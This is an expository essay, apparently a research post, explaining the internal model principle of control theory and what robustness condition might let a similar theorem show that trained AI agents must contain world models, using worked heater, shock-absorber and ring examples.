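# Which robustness condition on trained AI systems could do the work of structural stability in control theory

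## The internal model principle and the part that structural stability plays in it

The internal model principle is a theorem of control theory, the engineering mathematics of making a system hold a target, such as keeping a furnace at a set temperature or a ship on a heading. Under the theorem's assumptions, any controller that reaches the target exactly, and still does so after the system under control changes a little, contains a copy of the process that generates the target and the disturbances. Francis and Wonham (1975) proved the best-known version in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, and followed it with *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976).

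Some AI researchers would like a similar theorem for trained neural networks, showing that a network that performs well enough under enough variation must contain a model of its surroundings. The control theorem depends heavily on its condition about small changes to the system, which control theorists call structural stability. This condition has no obvious counterpart for a trained network, and looking for one has to start with what the condition does in the control theorem.

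### The regulator problem

Control theorists call the system under control the plant. It has a state x, an input u through which a controller acts on it, and an output y that somebody cares about. *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods* (Isidori and Marconi, 2008) defines the exosystem as a dynamical system that models all the outside inputs, including commands and disturbances. The exosystem is usually a mathematical description rather than a physical device. For example, a thermostat's unchanging set point r can be described by the differential equation r' = 0 (the prime means rate of change over time), whose solutions are all the constant set points. For a ship in regular waves, the exosystem would be an oscillator at the frequency of the waves.

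The tracking error, e = r − y, is the target r minus the output y. Regulation is perfect if the error goes to zero over time rather than settling at a small nonzero value. A controller works by error feedback if the error is its only input, so its input is zero while the error is zero.

For linear systems the whole arrangement fits in three lines. This is the form that Paunonen (2015), in *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems*, uses, apart from the sign of the error, which makes no difference here:

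- plant: x' = Ax + Bu + w, with output y = Cx + Du
- exosystem: v' = Sv, which produces the disturbance w = Ev and the reference r = −Fv
- controller: z' = G₁z + G₂e, with u = Kz

The designer chooses G₁, G₂ and K. The loop of plant and controller must be stable, the error must die out from every starting state, and it must still die out when A, B, C, D, E and F differ slightly from what the designer believed. This last condition does not cover changes in S, G₁, G₂ or K.

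### Three controllers for one heater

Take the smallest plant that shows the effect:

x' = −x + g u, with output y = x.

A small electric heater is a reasonable example, where x is the temperature above that of the room and u is the power. With the power off, x decays to zero. At constant power u, x settles at g u, so the gain g is the steady temperature rise per unit of power. The designer has measured g = 2 and wants to hold x at r = 10.

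The simplest controller applies a preset input, u = r/2. At g = 2, the input is 5 and x settles at exactly 10. If the true gain is 2.2, ten per cent higher, the same input takes x to 11. The error is then −1 and stays there, because the controller doesn't respond to it.

The obvious repair is to add a correction in proportion to the error: u = r/2 + 10e. Setting x' = 0 and solving gives the error at rest,

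e = (1 − g/2) r / (1 + 10g),

which at g = 2.2 comes to −1/23, or about −0.043. That is 23 times better than the preset. Turning the correction up from 10 to 100 brings it to about −0.0045. No finite setting brings it to zero. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes this as the state of the classical theory by the 1930s: error feedback by itself can shrink the final error, but only at the expense of high gain around the loop.

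If the controller has no preset and the error instead sets the *rate* at which the input changes, so that u' = e, the controller is an integrator. If the loop comes to rest, then u' = 0, so e = 0 whatever the value of g. The loop does come to rest for every positive g, because the roots of λ² + λ + g = 0 then have negative real parts and the error decays to zero. At g = 2, the error oscillates while shrinking like exp(−t/2). With a gain of 2.2, the input settles at 10/2.2, about 4.545, and the controller doesn't need to be given this value in advance.

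| Controller | Final error at g = 1.8 | at g = 2 | at g = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset, u = r/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Preset plus proportional feedback, u = r/2 + 10e | 0.053 | 0 | −0.043 |
| Integrator, u' = e | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, where g = 2, both controllers end with zero error, so a test at that value that measured only the final error could not tell them apart. The proportional controller reaches zero there because the designer's value of 2 happens to match the heater's, which makes the factor 1 − g/2 zero, while the integrator reaches zero because of its own form. Only requiring success at every g near 2 separates the two cases.

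An integrator is a model in the sense that it can generate the same signals as the exosystem. When e = 0, its equation u' = e becomes u' = 0, which has the same form as the exosystem's r' = 0. The integrator then generates a constant signal by itself, at whatever level the earlier errors left it. Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* describes it as the typical subsystem that generates all constant signals. This model includes neither the heater nor the room, so the theorem establishes a good deal less than people take the word "model" to mean.

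However thin the model is, it has to match the signal. If the target climbs steadily, r = t, the single integrator stays 1/g behind, or half a degree at g = 2. Removing that error takes two integrators in series. If the target is a sine wave at one radian per unit of time, the integrator's error at g = 2 has the same amplitude as the target, as it would with the heater off. An oscillator at that frequency inside a stable loop removes the error. A constant draught causes no lasting error with the single integrator, because a constant disturbance obeys the same equation as a constant target.

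### The theorem

The result of Francis and Wonham covers linear plants with any number of inputs and outputs. Suppose a controller keeps the loop stable and the output regulated under small perturbations, of specified types, in the system's parameters. Then it must use feedback of the regulated variable, and the loop must contain what they call a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics behind the references and disturbances. Wonham compresses the claim to one line:

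structurally stable perfect regulation ⇒ error feedback + internal model.

"Suitably reduplicated" has an exact meaning: one copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each regulated output. Let the exosystem's matrix S have the eigenvalues iω₁, …, iω_q, which are the frequencies present in the outside signals (a constant has frequency zero), and let there be p regulated outputs. Then for every k

dim ker(iω_k I − G₁) ≥ p.

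In words, a controller that receives no error must be able to sustain p independent oscillations at each outside frequency. Where S has a chain of linked states, as it does for a ramp, G₁ needs p chains at least as long. Paunonen proves that, given a stable loop, a controller solves the robust problem if and only if it has the p copies. For the heater, S = 0, p = 1 and the integrator has G₁ = 0, so the condition is 1 ≥ 1, which holds. The preset and the proportional controller have no state, so the left side is 0 and the condition fails.

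A controller can need several copies of the model even when the only outside signal is a single constant, as an example with two rooms shows. Two identical heaters, each with nominal gain 2, warm the rooms, and both rooms have a target of 10. One integrator serves both rooms, z' = e₁ + e₂, and sends the same power z to each heater. At the nominal gains, both rooms settle at 10. If the first gain rises to 2.2, the integrator comes to rest when e₁ + e₂ = 0, which happens at z = 20/4.2, and the rooms settle at about 10.48 and 9.52. The loop has feedback and a model of a constant, but it still fails because the two errors cancel in the sum. Two integrators, one per room, bring both errors to zero.

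The example of one heater shows why the theorem holds. Once the error is zero, the heater still needs an input of r/g to stay at 10. Since g may be anything near 2, the controller must be able to hold any value near 5, and when e = 0 no incoming signal indicates what g is. The controller's own state must therefore keep supplying the value. A state that can hold any value unchanged obeys z' = 0, which is the exosystem's equation. Feeding r to the controller directly doesn't remove this requirement, because the difference between r/2 and r/g depends on g and must still come from the stored state. If r is a sine wave instead of a constant, the same reasoning shows that the controller must contain an oscillator.

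Wonham separates a second, easier claim from the main one, and in that note proves it for plain sets and functions instead of linear equations. If error feedback is assumed from the start, perfect regulation implies an internal model even without perturbations, given internal stability and an exosystem whose state is detectable from the controller. In the heater example, a controller that receives only e and must hold x at r for every constant r has to generate r/2 from its own state once e is zero. Structural stability also rules out controllers that, like the preset, get the reference through a separate input and rely on a constant that happens to be right. This matters for neural networks because their inputs seldom reduce to an error signal.

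*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems (2017)* specifies the limits of the requirement. The controller needs to copy only unstable dynamics, which here include constants and steady oscillations, so a disturbance that fades away by itself needs no model. The copy is necessary even when there are no disturbances and the controller only has to follow a reference. When there are disturbances but no reference, the full condition may be stronger than necessary.

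### What "structural stability" means here

In this theory, regulation is structurally stable if one fixed controller keeps the loop stable and sends the error to zero for every plant whose parameters lie in some neighbourhood of the nominal ones. The set of changes under which a system must still succeed is called the perturbation family. For the heater, it is an interval of gains around 2.

Sontag stresses that the changes in the family fall on the plant and "most definitely not the controller"; an integrator that leaks even slightly no longer brings the error to zero. The exosystem also stays fixed. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, trace the name to the "structurally stable regulation" of the 1970s and note that when the exosystem itself changes, control theorists speak of adaptive regulation. That is a different problem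 because a fixed copy of the exosystem in the controller no longer matches the exosystem once it changes.

Mathematicians used the phrase "structural stability" first, with a different meaning. In the study of dynamical systems, Bin and colleagues explain, a system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the pattern of its trajectories the same, up to a continuous deformation. Under the preset controller, the heater obeys x' = −x + 5g, and every trajectory converges to a single rest point. A small change in g preserves this pattern but moves the rest point, for example from 10 to 11, so regulation fails. The exosystem r' = 0 is structurally unstable in the mathematicians' sense, because changing it to r' = −0.01r makes trajectories that were constant decay towards zero, and the theorem depends on the exosystem staying exactly as it is. From here on,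 the phrase has only its control-theory meaning.

The family can be fairly wide for linear plants that stay linear, because a stable linear loop driven by a given set of frequencies settles into those frequencies and no others, and the internal model can supply them. Nonlinear changes break this by introducing new frequencies. Bin and colleagues consider a plant subject to a disturbance that is some function of a single oscillation. If the function gains a small cubic term, the disturbance acquires a component at three times the frequency (sin³t contains sin 3t), which a controller with one oscillator cannot cancel. A second oscillator would deal with that component, but other small changes bring in others. They prove that if the perturbations must be small but can take any form, there are problems that no smooth controller with finitely many states can solve exactly, even when the basic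 frequency is known. They recommend aiming for approximate regulation in uncertain nonlinear systems. Integrators are more robust than most internal models. For small constant signals, and with the rest of the loop suitably stable, they tolerate small nonlinear changes to the plant, since a loop at rest still has u' = 0.

So a family can be too wide for any controller to handle, and with no condition at all the theorem does not hold. Sontag gives the limiting case of a system whose output is always zero, which regulates perfectly but contains nothing that could generate the outside signals. Some extra condition has to exclude it, and structural stability is only one option. Sontag was thinking of the bacterium *E. coli*, whose chemical sensing adapts to constant concentrations. Structural stability there would require perfect adaptation even with arbitrary direct connections from the outside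 chemical to the motor, which "seems difficult to check experimentally". He instead assumes that the output must reflect sudden changes in the input, and with some technical conditions this implies an internal model. In the *E. coli* model he examines, the internal model is an integrator, in the form of the total concentration of receptors. He regards the principle more as a template for many theorems than as a single theorem. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reviews several decades of its use in those three fields.

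### From heaters to trained networks

A neural network is a program with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the program on examples or simulated tasks, scores the results and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Training an agent, which is a system that acts, produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes and any goal it receives. Regret is how much worse an agent does on a task than the best possible policy would. Distribution shift is a change between training and use in the process that generates the data or the environment.

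The heater example illustrates all four terms. Suppose a network learns to control the heater in a simulator where g is always 2, and the score is the final error. The preset rule u = r/2 and the integrator both have zero regret there, so training on this score does not favor the integrator. If the network learns the preset rule and is then installed on a heater with gain 2.2, the change in gain is a distribution shift. The best policy still reaches zero error on the new heater, but the network is off by one degree, so its regret is one degree.

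Suppose the network is instead trained on heaters with every gain from 1.8 to 2.2 and must reach zero final error on all of them. A network without memory cannot do this, and the reason does not depend on linearity. Such a network always produces the same output when it observes r = 10 and x = 10, but holding the temperature there takes an input of 5 when the gain is 2 and 4.545 when it is 2.2. Any network that succeeds must therefore have an internal state that settles at different values for different gains and stays there, as an integrator's state does.

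Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, calls results of this kind selection theorems. A selection theorem identifies what sort of agent a selection process, such as evolution, market competition or the training of a network, will favour across some broad class of environments. A result about the best-performing systems counts even if it doesn't mention selection. His standard examples are the coherence theorems, which show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility, though he thinks neither their assumptions nor their conclusions quite fit real agents. *The internal model principle, a straightforward explanation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concentrates on explaining the theorem, but its author was also interested in whether the principle is a selection theorem. On a plain reading it is, because it derives a statement about a system's internal structure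 from its performance.

The theorem is difficult to apply when no one has specified which parameters can vary. Somebody varied g in the simulator because it appeared in an equation the designer had written, and the network ended up with something like an integrator as a result. For a language model that edits software or answers customers, the counterpart to the plant is the codebase or the customer. No one has an equation for either, so there is no list of parameters to vary and no nominal value to stay near. The division into plant, exosystem and controller is also a matter of choice. Only the network has a complete list of parameters, but its weights are part of the controller, where the theorem allows no changes. Until someone specifies a perturbation family and a standard of success for such a system, the theorem's condition can't be stated, so the theorem implies nothing about what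 the network contains.

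## What a replacement for structural stability must do

Any set of changes can be called a perturbation family. Whether a system that succeeds under those changes must contain a model depends on the step of the proof that uses them. The control theorists' proofs make this step explicit.

### Wonham's two assertions

Wonham states the internal model principle as two assertions, the easier one first:

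- Assertion 1: error feedback + perfect regulation ⇒ internal model
- Assertion 2: structurally stable perfect regulation ⇒ error feedback + internal model

Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, proved a version of Assertion 1 for abstract automata. In the 2018 form, time runs in steps and the whole system has a state made of three parts: x_E for the exosystem, x_C for the controller and x_P for the plant. The exosystem moves by its own rule α_E, whatever the other two do. K is the set of states in which the tracking error is zero. Wonham makes four assumptions:

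- Internal stability: from any starting state, the system ends up on an attractor that has exactly one total state for each exosystem state. Once the transients are over, x_E therefore fixes the controller's state, i_C(x_E), and the plant's state, i_P(x_E).
- Perfect regulation: the attractor lies inside K.
- Error feedback: while the system is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
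- Detectability: two different exosystem states on the attractor lead, sooner or later, to different controller states.

Wonham omits the proof, but it is short. On the attractor the error is zero, so the controller follows some rule of its own, α_C. When the exosystem steps from x_E to α_E(x_E), the controller must step from i_C(x_E) to i_C(α_E(x_E)), which means that

α_C(i_C(x_E)) = i_C(α_E(x_E)).

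The controller's rule therefore updates the controller's states in the same way as the exosystem's rule updates the exosystem's. If two exosystem states shared a controller state, the controller would pass through the same sequence of states forever from either one, which detectability rules out. So each exosystem state has its own controller state, and the controller's copy of the exosystem is complete.

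This argument doesn't need to vary any parameter because it assumes error feedback. A network that takes in text, images or instructions doesn't satisfy that assumption, so a theorem about such a network has to resemble Assertion 2.

### Rich parameter perturbation

In Assertion 2 the controller may receive anything, and its next state is α_C[x_E, x_P, x_C]. Wonham introduces a parameter µ with three parts, µ_E, µ_P and µ_C. They shift the exosystem's, plant's and controller's states on the attractor through three maps R, S and T. The controller's rule must then satisfy

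α_C[R(µ_E)(x_E), S(µ_P)(i_P(x_E)), T(µ_C)(i_C(x_E))] = T(µ_C)(i_C(α_E(x_E))).

The left side is the next controller state, computed from the three present states. The right side is the state the controller must be in after the exosystem steps. Only the left side contains µ_E and µ_P.

Holding x_E and µ_C fixed determines both the controller's present state and the next state it must reach. As µ_E and µ_P vary, the exosystem's state and the plant's state each run through all their possible values, by an assumption Wonham calls Rich Parameter Perturbation. The value of α_C stays the same throughout, so α_C cannot depend on its first two arguments. On the attractor, then, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. This is error feedback, which is derived here rather than assumed, and the internal model follows by Assertion 1.

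The heater provides a numerical example of the same step. Suppose the controller stores one value z, applies it directly as the power, and updates it by a rule that may use r, x and z. To hold the temperature at r, z must equal r/g and stay there. If the gain g is always 2, z = 5 occurs only with r = 10, and the rule "set z to r/2" works. If g can be anything from 1.8 to 2.2, z = 5 also occurs with r = 9 and r = 11. The rule must return 5 in all three cases, but r/2 returns 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for r = 9, 10 and 11. Since r and x differ among the cases and the required answer doesn't, the 5 can only come from z.

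Wonham's assumption is very strong, and the heater does not quite meet it. Perfect regulation forces x = r, so r and x cannot vary independently. They could do so only if µ also changed which combinations count as zero error, as it would if the thermometer's scale drifted. But the argument about z = 5 relies only on one controller state occurring together with several different outside states, and its conclusion holds over the range of r for which this happens.

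### How little variation is enough

Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2013), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in Robust Output Regulation*, asked how far a designer must narrow the family before a smaller internal model is enough. They consider linear plants and controllers that receive only the error. For a plant with p outputs, the classical theorem requires the internal model to contain p copies of the exosystem's dynamics. They knew of no earlier study of whether a restricted family needs fewer copies. Cavin and McGrath (1981), in *On internal models for specified plant parameter variations*, had addressed the related question of when a suitable internal model exists at all if only specified parameters change. They showed that one exists if the changes do not affect the outside signals' dynamics and the nominal plant does not block those signals on their way from input to output.

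The answer that Paunonen and Pohjolainen give runs through the plant's transfer function,

P(λ) = C(λI − A)⁻¹B + D.

At λ = iω, this matrix converts an input that oscillates at frequency ω into the steady output it produces. For constant signals ω is zero, and the heater has P(0) = g. Take a controller that works on the nominal plant, and a change to the plant that keeps the loop stable. In the case without linked exosystem states, the controller still works if and only if, for each frequency ω_k of the exosystem, it has a state z such that

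G₁z = iω_k z and P̃(iω_k)Kz = −Fφ_k.

Here P̃ is the changed plant's transfer function and −Fφ_k is the part of the target at frequency ω_k. The first equation means that the controller can sustain the oscillation z without receiving any error. The second means that the resulting input Kz makes the plant's output equal to the target.

The change to the plant enters these equations only through P̃(iω_k), so a change that leaves the transfer function unchanged at the exosystem's frequencies does not affect regulation. For example, if heaters follow x' = a(−x + 2u) and differ only in their speed a > 0, then P(0) = 2 for all of them. The preset power u = r/2 reaches zero error on every one, so no number of tests on these heaters would reveal that it fails when the gain changes. Paunonen and Pohjolainen give the example of a damped wave equation with two inputs and two outputs. A controller with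 a single state tracks constant targets there despite small changes in the damping, because the damping coefficient cancels out of P(0).

The second equation also gives a lower bound on the number of copies of ω_k in the controller. If the plant has as many inputs as outputs and P̃(iω_k) is invertible, then Kz = −P̃(iω_k)⁻¹Fφ_k, which is the input that plant needs to produce the target. If m of these inputs, taken across the whole family of plants, are linearly independent, the controller must have at least m independent states that oscillate at ω_k by themselves, and so at least m copies of that frequency. A controller that receives only the error must contain at least one copy even if the plant never changes.

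### Three shock absorbers

Paunonen and Pohjolainen illustrate the count with three identical, unconnected shock absorbers. Each one's position q obeys q'' + cq' + q = f, where the damping c is nominally 1 and f is the force the controller applies. All three positions have to follow the same signal, which can be a constant for simplicity.

The smallest controller has one integrator, which accumulates the first absorber's error and sends the same force to all three absorbers. At rest, the spring alone balances the force, so changes in damping do not affect where the absorbers settle. If all three springs become ten per cent stiffer, the integrator raises the common force until the first absorber is back on target, which also brings the other two back to theirs. If only the second spring stiffens by that amount, the second absorber settles at about 91 per cent of its target, because the controller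 receives only the first absorber's error.

If the first absorber can change on its own but the second and third only change together, the needed forces have the form (a, b, b). These forces span two dimensions, so the controller needs at least two copies. Paunonen and Pohjolainen show that two are enough by building a controller that integrates the errors of the first two absorbers and sends one force to the first and another to the remaining pair. If all three absorbers can change independently, the controller needs three copies.

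| Changes the controller must survive (constant target) | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Damping of each absorber, separately | 1 |
| The same change in steady response for all three | 1 |
| One change for the first absorber, another for the second and third | 2 |
| A separate change for each absorber | 3 |
| Arbitrary small changes, including couplings between absorbers | 3 |

The last two rows are interesting because separate changes to three unconnected absorbers are a tiny part of the ways the plant could change, yet a controller that survives them already has the full internal model. It will therefore also survive any coupling between the absorbers that leaves the loop stable.

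Paunonen and Pohjolainen state the example for a target that oscillates at any frequency β, but their stability calculation omits the term iβ. The calculation is correct as printed for constant targets. At β = 1 their gains make the loop unstable, although other gains would stabilise it with the same number of copies. The damping also matters for an oscillating target, because it no longer drops out of the transfer function. Whether a given change belongs to a useful family therefore depends on the signal the system has to follow.

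A shorter companion paper, *Robustness Properties of Controllers with Reduced Order Internal Models*, analyzes two absorbers with constant targets. The one-integrator controller survives precisely those changes that affect the steady response of both absorbers equally, provided the loop stays stable. The paper also treats a metal bar with two heating elements and targets of 1 and 2 for its two temperature readings. A one-state controller holds both targets under a small change only if the outputs that the old inputs now produce are still in the ratio 1 to 2.

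Paunonen and Pohjolainen's strongest result is that a controller must contain all p copies if it survives every rank-one change of size below ε in any one of the matrices A, B, C or D, however small ε is. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column and a row. Adding one to D, for example, feeds one combination of the inputs into one pattern of outputs. The proof uses p changes that push the output in different directions, so that the needed inputs are linearly independent. As the changes shrink, these inputs get closer together but stay independent. Earlier proofs in this style also relied on robustness to errors in the equations that turn the exosystem's state into the reference. The new theorem doesn't need this, which is useful because designers usually know their references accurately.

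### An internal model without structural stability

Sontag obtains an internal model without perturbing the system. His theorem covers systems with one input w and one output y, and does not divide them into plant and controller. In place of structural stability, he assumes a uniform relative degree. This means that some derivative of y depends directly on the present value of w, with a coefficient that is never zero, while y and its lower derivatives do not depend directly on w. A sudden change in the input therefore always shows in the output.

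A heater with a constant draught w and a target of zero shows how the proof goes:

x' = −x + gz + w, z' = −x, y = x.

The first derivative of the output, y' = −y + gz + w, contains w with coefficient 1. If the output stays at zero, y' is also zero, so w = −gz. The state z therefore equals the draught up to a fixed factor. When y = 0, z obeys z' = 0, whose solutions are constants. This argument works even if g is a single known number. In the general proof, Sontag sets y and its derivatives to zero and solves for the input as a function of the remaining state. That state must then be able to reproduce every signal in the class. The proof also requires two technical conditions that linear systems satisfy automatically, and an exosystem that keeps returning close to wherever it started.

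The assumption about derivatives excludes controllers that succeed by cancellation. For example, a controller could measure the draught w and apply u = −w/2 to a heater with gain g = 2. The heater then obeys x' = −x + 2(−w/2) + w = −x. This equation no longer contains w, so no derivative of the output depends on the draught and Sontag's theorem doesn't apply. Structural stability also excludes this controller, but for a different reason. If g changes to 2.2, the cancellation is no longer exact and x settles at −0.1w.

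Robustness is therefore one of several conditions that can rule out success by an exact match of constants. Two others are error feedback and Sontag's requirement of a visible, temporary error. A theorem about trained agents could in principle assume that an agent errs briefly after every relevant change in its surroundings and then recovers completely. However, Sontag's theorem places the model only somewhere in the whole system, so for an agent acting in an environment, the model could lie in the environment.

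### Five requirements

For the robustness route, the proofs suggest five requirements on a replacement for structural stability:

1. What varies lies outside the supposed model.
2. One fixed system succeeds on every member of the family.
3. The family varies things that affect what the system must do to succeed.
4. Something stays the same across the whole family, and it is this that the system can be shown to model.
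5. Success is strict enough to exclude near misses.

No control theorist gives this list. Requirements 1, 2 and 4 are explicit in the standard definitions. The definitions also require an error of exactly zero, which is the control version of requirement 5. Requirement 3 generalises Wonham's rich perturbation and the count of needed inputs. Its wording is an interpretation, and so is the application of all five requirements to trained systems. A condition that meets all five is a reasonable hypothesis for a theorem, but somebody would still have to prove the theorem.

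**What varies.** Wonham's argument fixes the controller's state, varies everything outside the controller, and then infers a property of α_C, the single rule that appears in the equation for every µ. If the controller's rule varied too, there would be no single function to draw a conclusion about. Wonham's µ_C shifts only the controller's state and leaves the rule unchanged. Varying the controller can also make success impossible. If the family includes even a slight leak in the heater's integrator, the integrator no longer succeeds across the family, so a theorem about systems that succeed doesn't apply to it. In a trained network, the supposed model would be in the weights and internal states, so on this requirement the variation belongs in the environment, the task or the data.

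The controller must stay fixed while the plant varies. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* defines a controller as robustly regulating if it stabilises the given plant and regulates every plant that it stabilises. Paunonen and Pohjolainen's count also depends on the controller staying fixed, because all the states z that it counts belong to one matrix G₁. If each plant could have its own controller, each controller would need only one such state. A designer who may choose a new preset for each heater's gain can use r/1.8 on one, r/2 on the next and r/2.2 on the third, and get zero error every time with no memory.

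For a trained system, the natural reading is that the weights must be final before anyone picks the member of the family. Retraining for each environment breaks this requirement, but the system can still adapt within a task through memory, because the memory is part of the fixed system, like the integrator's stored value. The inputs also must not reveal which member of the family the system is facing, which is easy to get wrong by accident. If the network receives g among its inputs, for example, it can compute r/g directly and needs no stored state.

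**The variation must be rich enough**, or the step that removes the outside arguments from α_C fails. The heaters that differ only in speed are an infinite family, yet the preset rule still works for all of them. The necessity proof in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* also depends on rich variation. It uses a free matrix to describe all the plants that a controller stabilises, and lets one block of that matrix take every value. Different values of the block isolate different elements of the signal generator, which is the exosystem's counterpart in that paper. A single value would give information about only one combination of those elements.

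Paunonen and Pohjolainen's measure of richness is the number of independent inputs that success requires across the family. It does not depend on the number of members or the size of the changes, which can be arbitrarily small. For a trained agent, ten thousand environments that all call for the same behaviour would count as one. A researcher can check for such duplication by working out the best policy for each member separately and seeing whether the policies differ. Richness also has an upper limit, because success must remain possible across the family. Cavin and McGrath's conditions guarantee this for linear plants, but Bin and colleagues proved that unrestricted small nonlinear changes can make success impossible.

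**What remains the same.** After showing that the controller follows its own rule, Wonham identifies that rule with the exosystem's dynamics, α_E. This works because his perturbations move the exosystem to a neighbouring trajectory without changing its dynamics. If the perturbations also changed the dynamics, one controller would have to copy every version of them. A linear controller that must follow sine waves at frequencies 1 and 1.1 needs an oscillator for each, and no finite number of oscillators can cover a whole interval of frequencies.

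A controller can exploit a fixed quantity without containing a model of it. When the gain is always 2, for example, the preset controller uses the factor 1/2 and contains no model in the theorem's sense. The controller ends up containing the exosystem's law because the exosystem's state varies from case to case while the law governing it stays the same. Anyone proposing a condition for trained systems should therefore name a process whose state varies but whose law stays fixed, such as the movement of objects under fixed physical laws.

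Systems that interact with people or software raise a further difficulty. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) states that in the control setting, the exosystem receives no input from the plant or the controller. A customer talking to a trained system is not an exosystem, because the customer's next message depends on the system's last answer. Control theorists meet a milder form of this problem. Bin and colleagues point out that in nonlinear systems, the exosystem and the plant jointly determine the signals that the controller must reproduce. Bin and Marconi call the robustness and simple structure of the linear regulator "linear artefacts". Trained systems are nonlinear, so it may be hard to say in advance which part of the environment should appear in the model.

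If success requires zero error, an error-feedback controller must supply whatever input the plant still needs from its own state, because it receives no signal once the error is zero. This no longer follows if success allows a small error, because the controller can amplify that error. With u = ke and no stored state, the heater's error at rest is r/(1 + kg). For r = 10 and any heater gain g of at least 1.8, k = 5,600 brings the error below 0.001, and a large enough k meets any tolerance above zero. Bin and colleagues call this *practical regulation*, meaning that the designer can make the remaining error as small as desired by tuning the controller. A controller with no memory achieves it for the whole family of heaters, so a tolerance would exclude this controller only if k were also limited.

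Trained systems rarely reach zero regret, so a theorem about them will need a version of the principle that survives small errors. Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias (2008), in *An approximate internal model principle*, worked on this for biological systems, allowing the output to settle within a neighbourhood of zero but still requiring the system to detect its input signals. A theorem for trained agents would have to link the size of the regret to the accuracy of the model, and state what prevents an agent from getting low regret by other means. Bin and colleagues suggest a different relaxation for nonlinear plants, in which the part of the error at the main frequency must vanish but the rest may remain. The counterpart for a trained agent would be to require no failures on one narrow property that a researcher can check, and to tolerate errors elsewhere.

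## What counts as being forced to contain a model

Linking an agent's regret to the accuracy of its model requires a definition of "model", and researchers use several. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a plain policy can count as an implicit world model.

Three definitions of a model matter for a theorem about trained agents. Under the first, the controller's states copy the dynamics of the exosystem. A *recoverable model* is a description of the environment that one can compute from the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent uses it. A *used model* is an internal state that tracks the environment, and altering it changes the agent's behaviour correspondingly. A system can have a model in one of these senses but not the others.

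### A copy, on a ring of squares

*Algebraic Preliminaries*, the first chapter of a textbook by Wonham and Cai, sketches the internal model principle for plain sets and functions. A small example shows what "model" means there. Twelve squares, numbered 0 to 11, form a ring. A target moves one square right at every step, and from 11 it goes to 0. An agent on the same ring steps right if it shares the target's square and otherwise stands still. If the agent is on 7 and the target on 3, the target arrives four steps later, and they move together from then on.

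The good states are the twelve in which the agent and the target share a square. In those states, the agent's next square depends only on its present one, and each target position corresponds to a different agent position, so the theorem applies. The agent's position, with the rule "add one, and go from 11 to 0", is an exact copy of the target's position and its rule.

The copy is faithful but minimal. The agent's strategy is a single repeated action plus a rule for waiting. The state that does the copying is the agent's location, which an observer could just as well count as part of the world.

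An agent that can see could replace this one. It looks for the target and steps to the square after it. Once it has caught up, it makes exactly the same moves as the blind agent, so the theorem applies to it too. Its next square "depends only on its present one" because it is always on the target's square, even though it finds the target by looking. If the lights go out, the blind agent can continue but the seeing agent can't.

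Perturbations can separate the two, as they do in Wonham's argument for structurally stable regulation. Suppose the agent must stay k squares behind the target, k differs from case to case, and a signal shows only whether the distance is correct. Stepping to the square just after the target's current one then fails unless k is 0. Stepping right when the signal shows the correct distance, and standing still otherwise, works for every k. However, an agent that sees the target and has some memory could store k and keep looking, and this family of perturbations would not rule it out.

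### Recovering a model and using one

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances of reaching each state s′ after taking action a in state s. They prove that such an approximation can be computed from the policy of any agent that does well enough on enough goals. The computation uses only what the agent would do, not its internal workings.

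Thobani proposes a stricter standard in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. The agent must use variables in the model as predictions of variables in the environment, and the match between them must help explain why the agent succeeds. The integrator from the heater example meets this standard reasonably well. If somebody changes its stored power from 5 to 6, a heater with gain 2 starts warming towards 12 instead of 10, until the error corrects the stored value.

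### Systems that satisfy a theorem and miss its point

The best-known theorem of this kind is older and much weaker than the internal model principle. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that produces an event R, a system that produces an event S, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. They prove that for the simplest optimal regulator, R is a function of S, written R = h(S).

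For the proof, suppose that for the same S the regulator sometimes chooses a response leading to one outcome and sometimes a response leading to another. Shifting probability towards the likelier outcome lowers the entropy. With two outcomes, going from 60/40 to 70/30 lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes outcomes for a given S, so it needs only one response per S, and using only one makes R a function of S. Conant and Ashby call this function a model. They grant that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

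Under the theorem, even a constant function can count as a model. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and so the theorem counts it as a model of the hole's location. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection to constant policies. The entropy criterion also doesn't require the ball to go in, because missing every time is just as predictable.

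At a gain of 2, the heater's preset rule also meets Conant and Ashby's criterion for a model, because its power is a function of the target. Structural stability was needed to exclude this same controller.

The fixed putter contains no model in any of the three senses. We can exclude it by requiring that different situations need different actions, because on a level green it would miss most holes. But this requirement guarantees only a reflex, where each situation triggers its own action.

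Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, meet the definition of a faithful copy because their states match one to one and move by the same rule. A model is also trivially recoverable, since anyone who knows that the clocks agree can read Brighton time off the Aberystwyth clock. But neither clock uses the other. If somebody turns back the hands in Brighton, the clock in Aberystwyth doesn't change. A theorem can exclude the pair by requiring the controller to get back into step after a disturbance.

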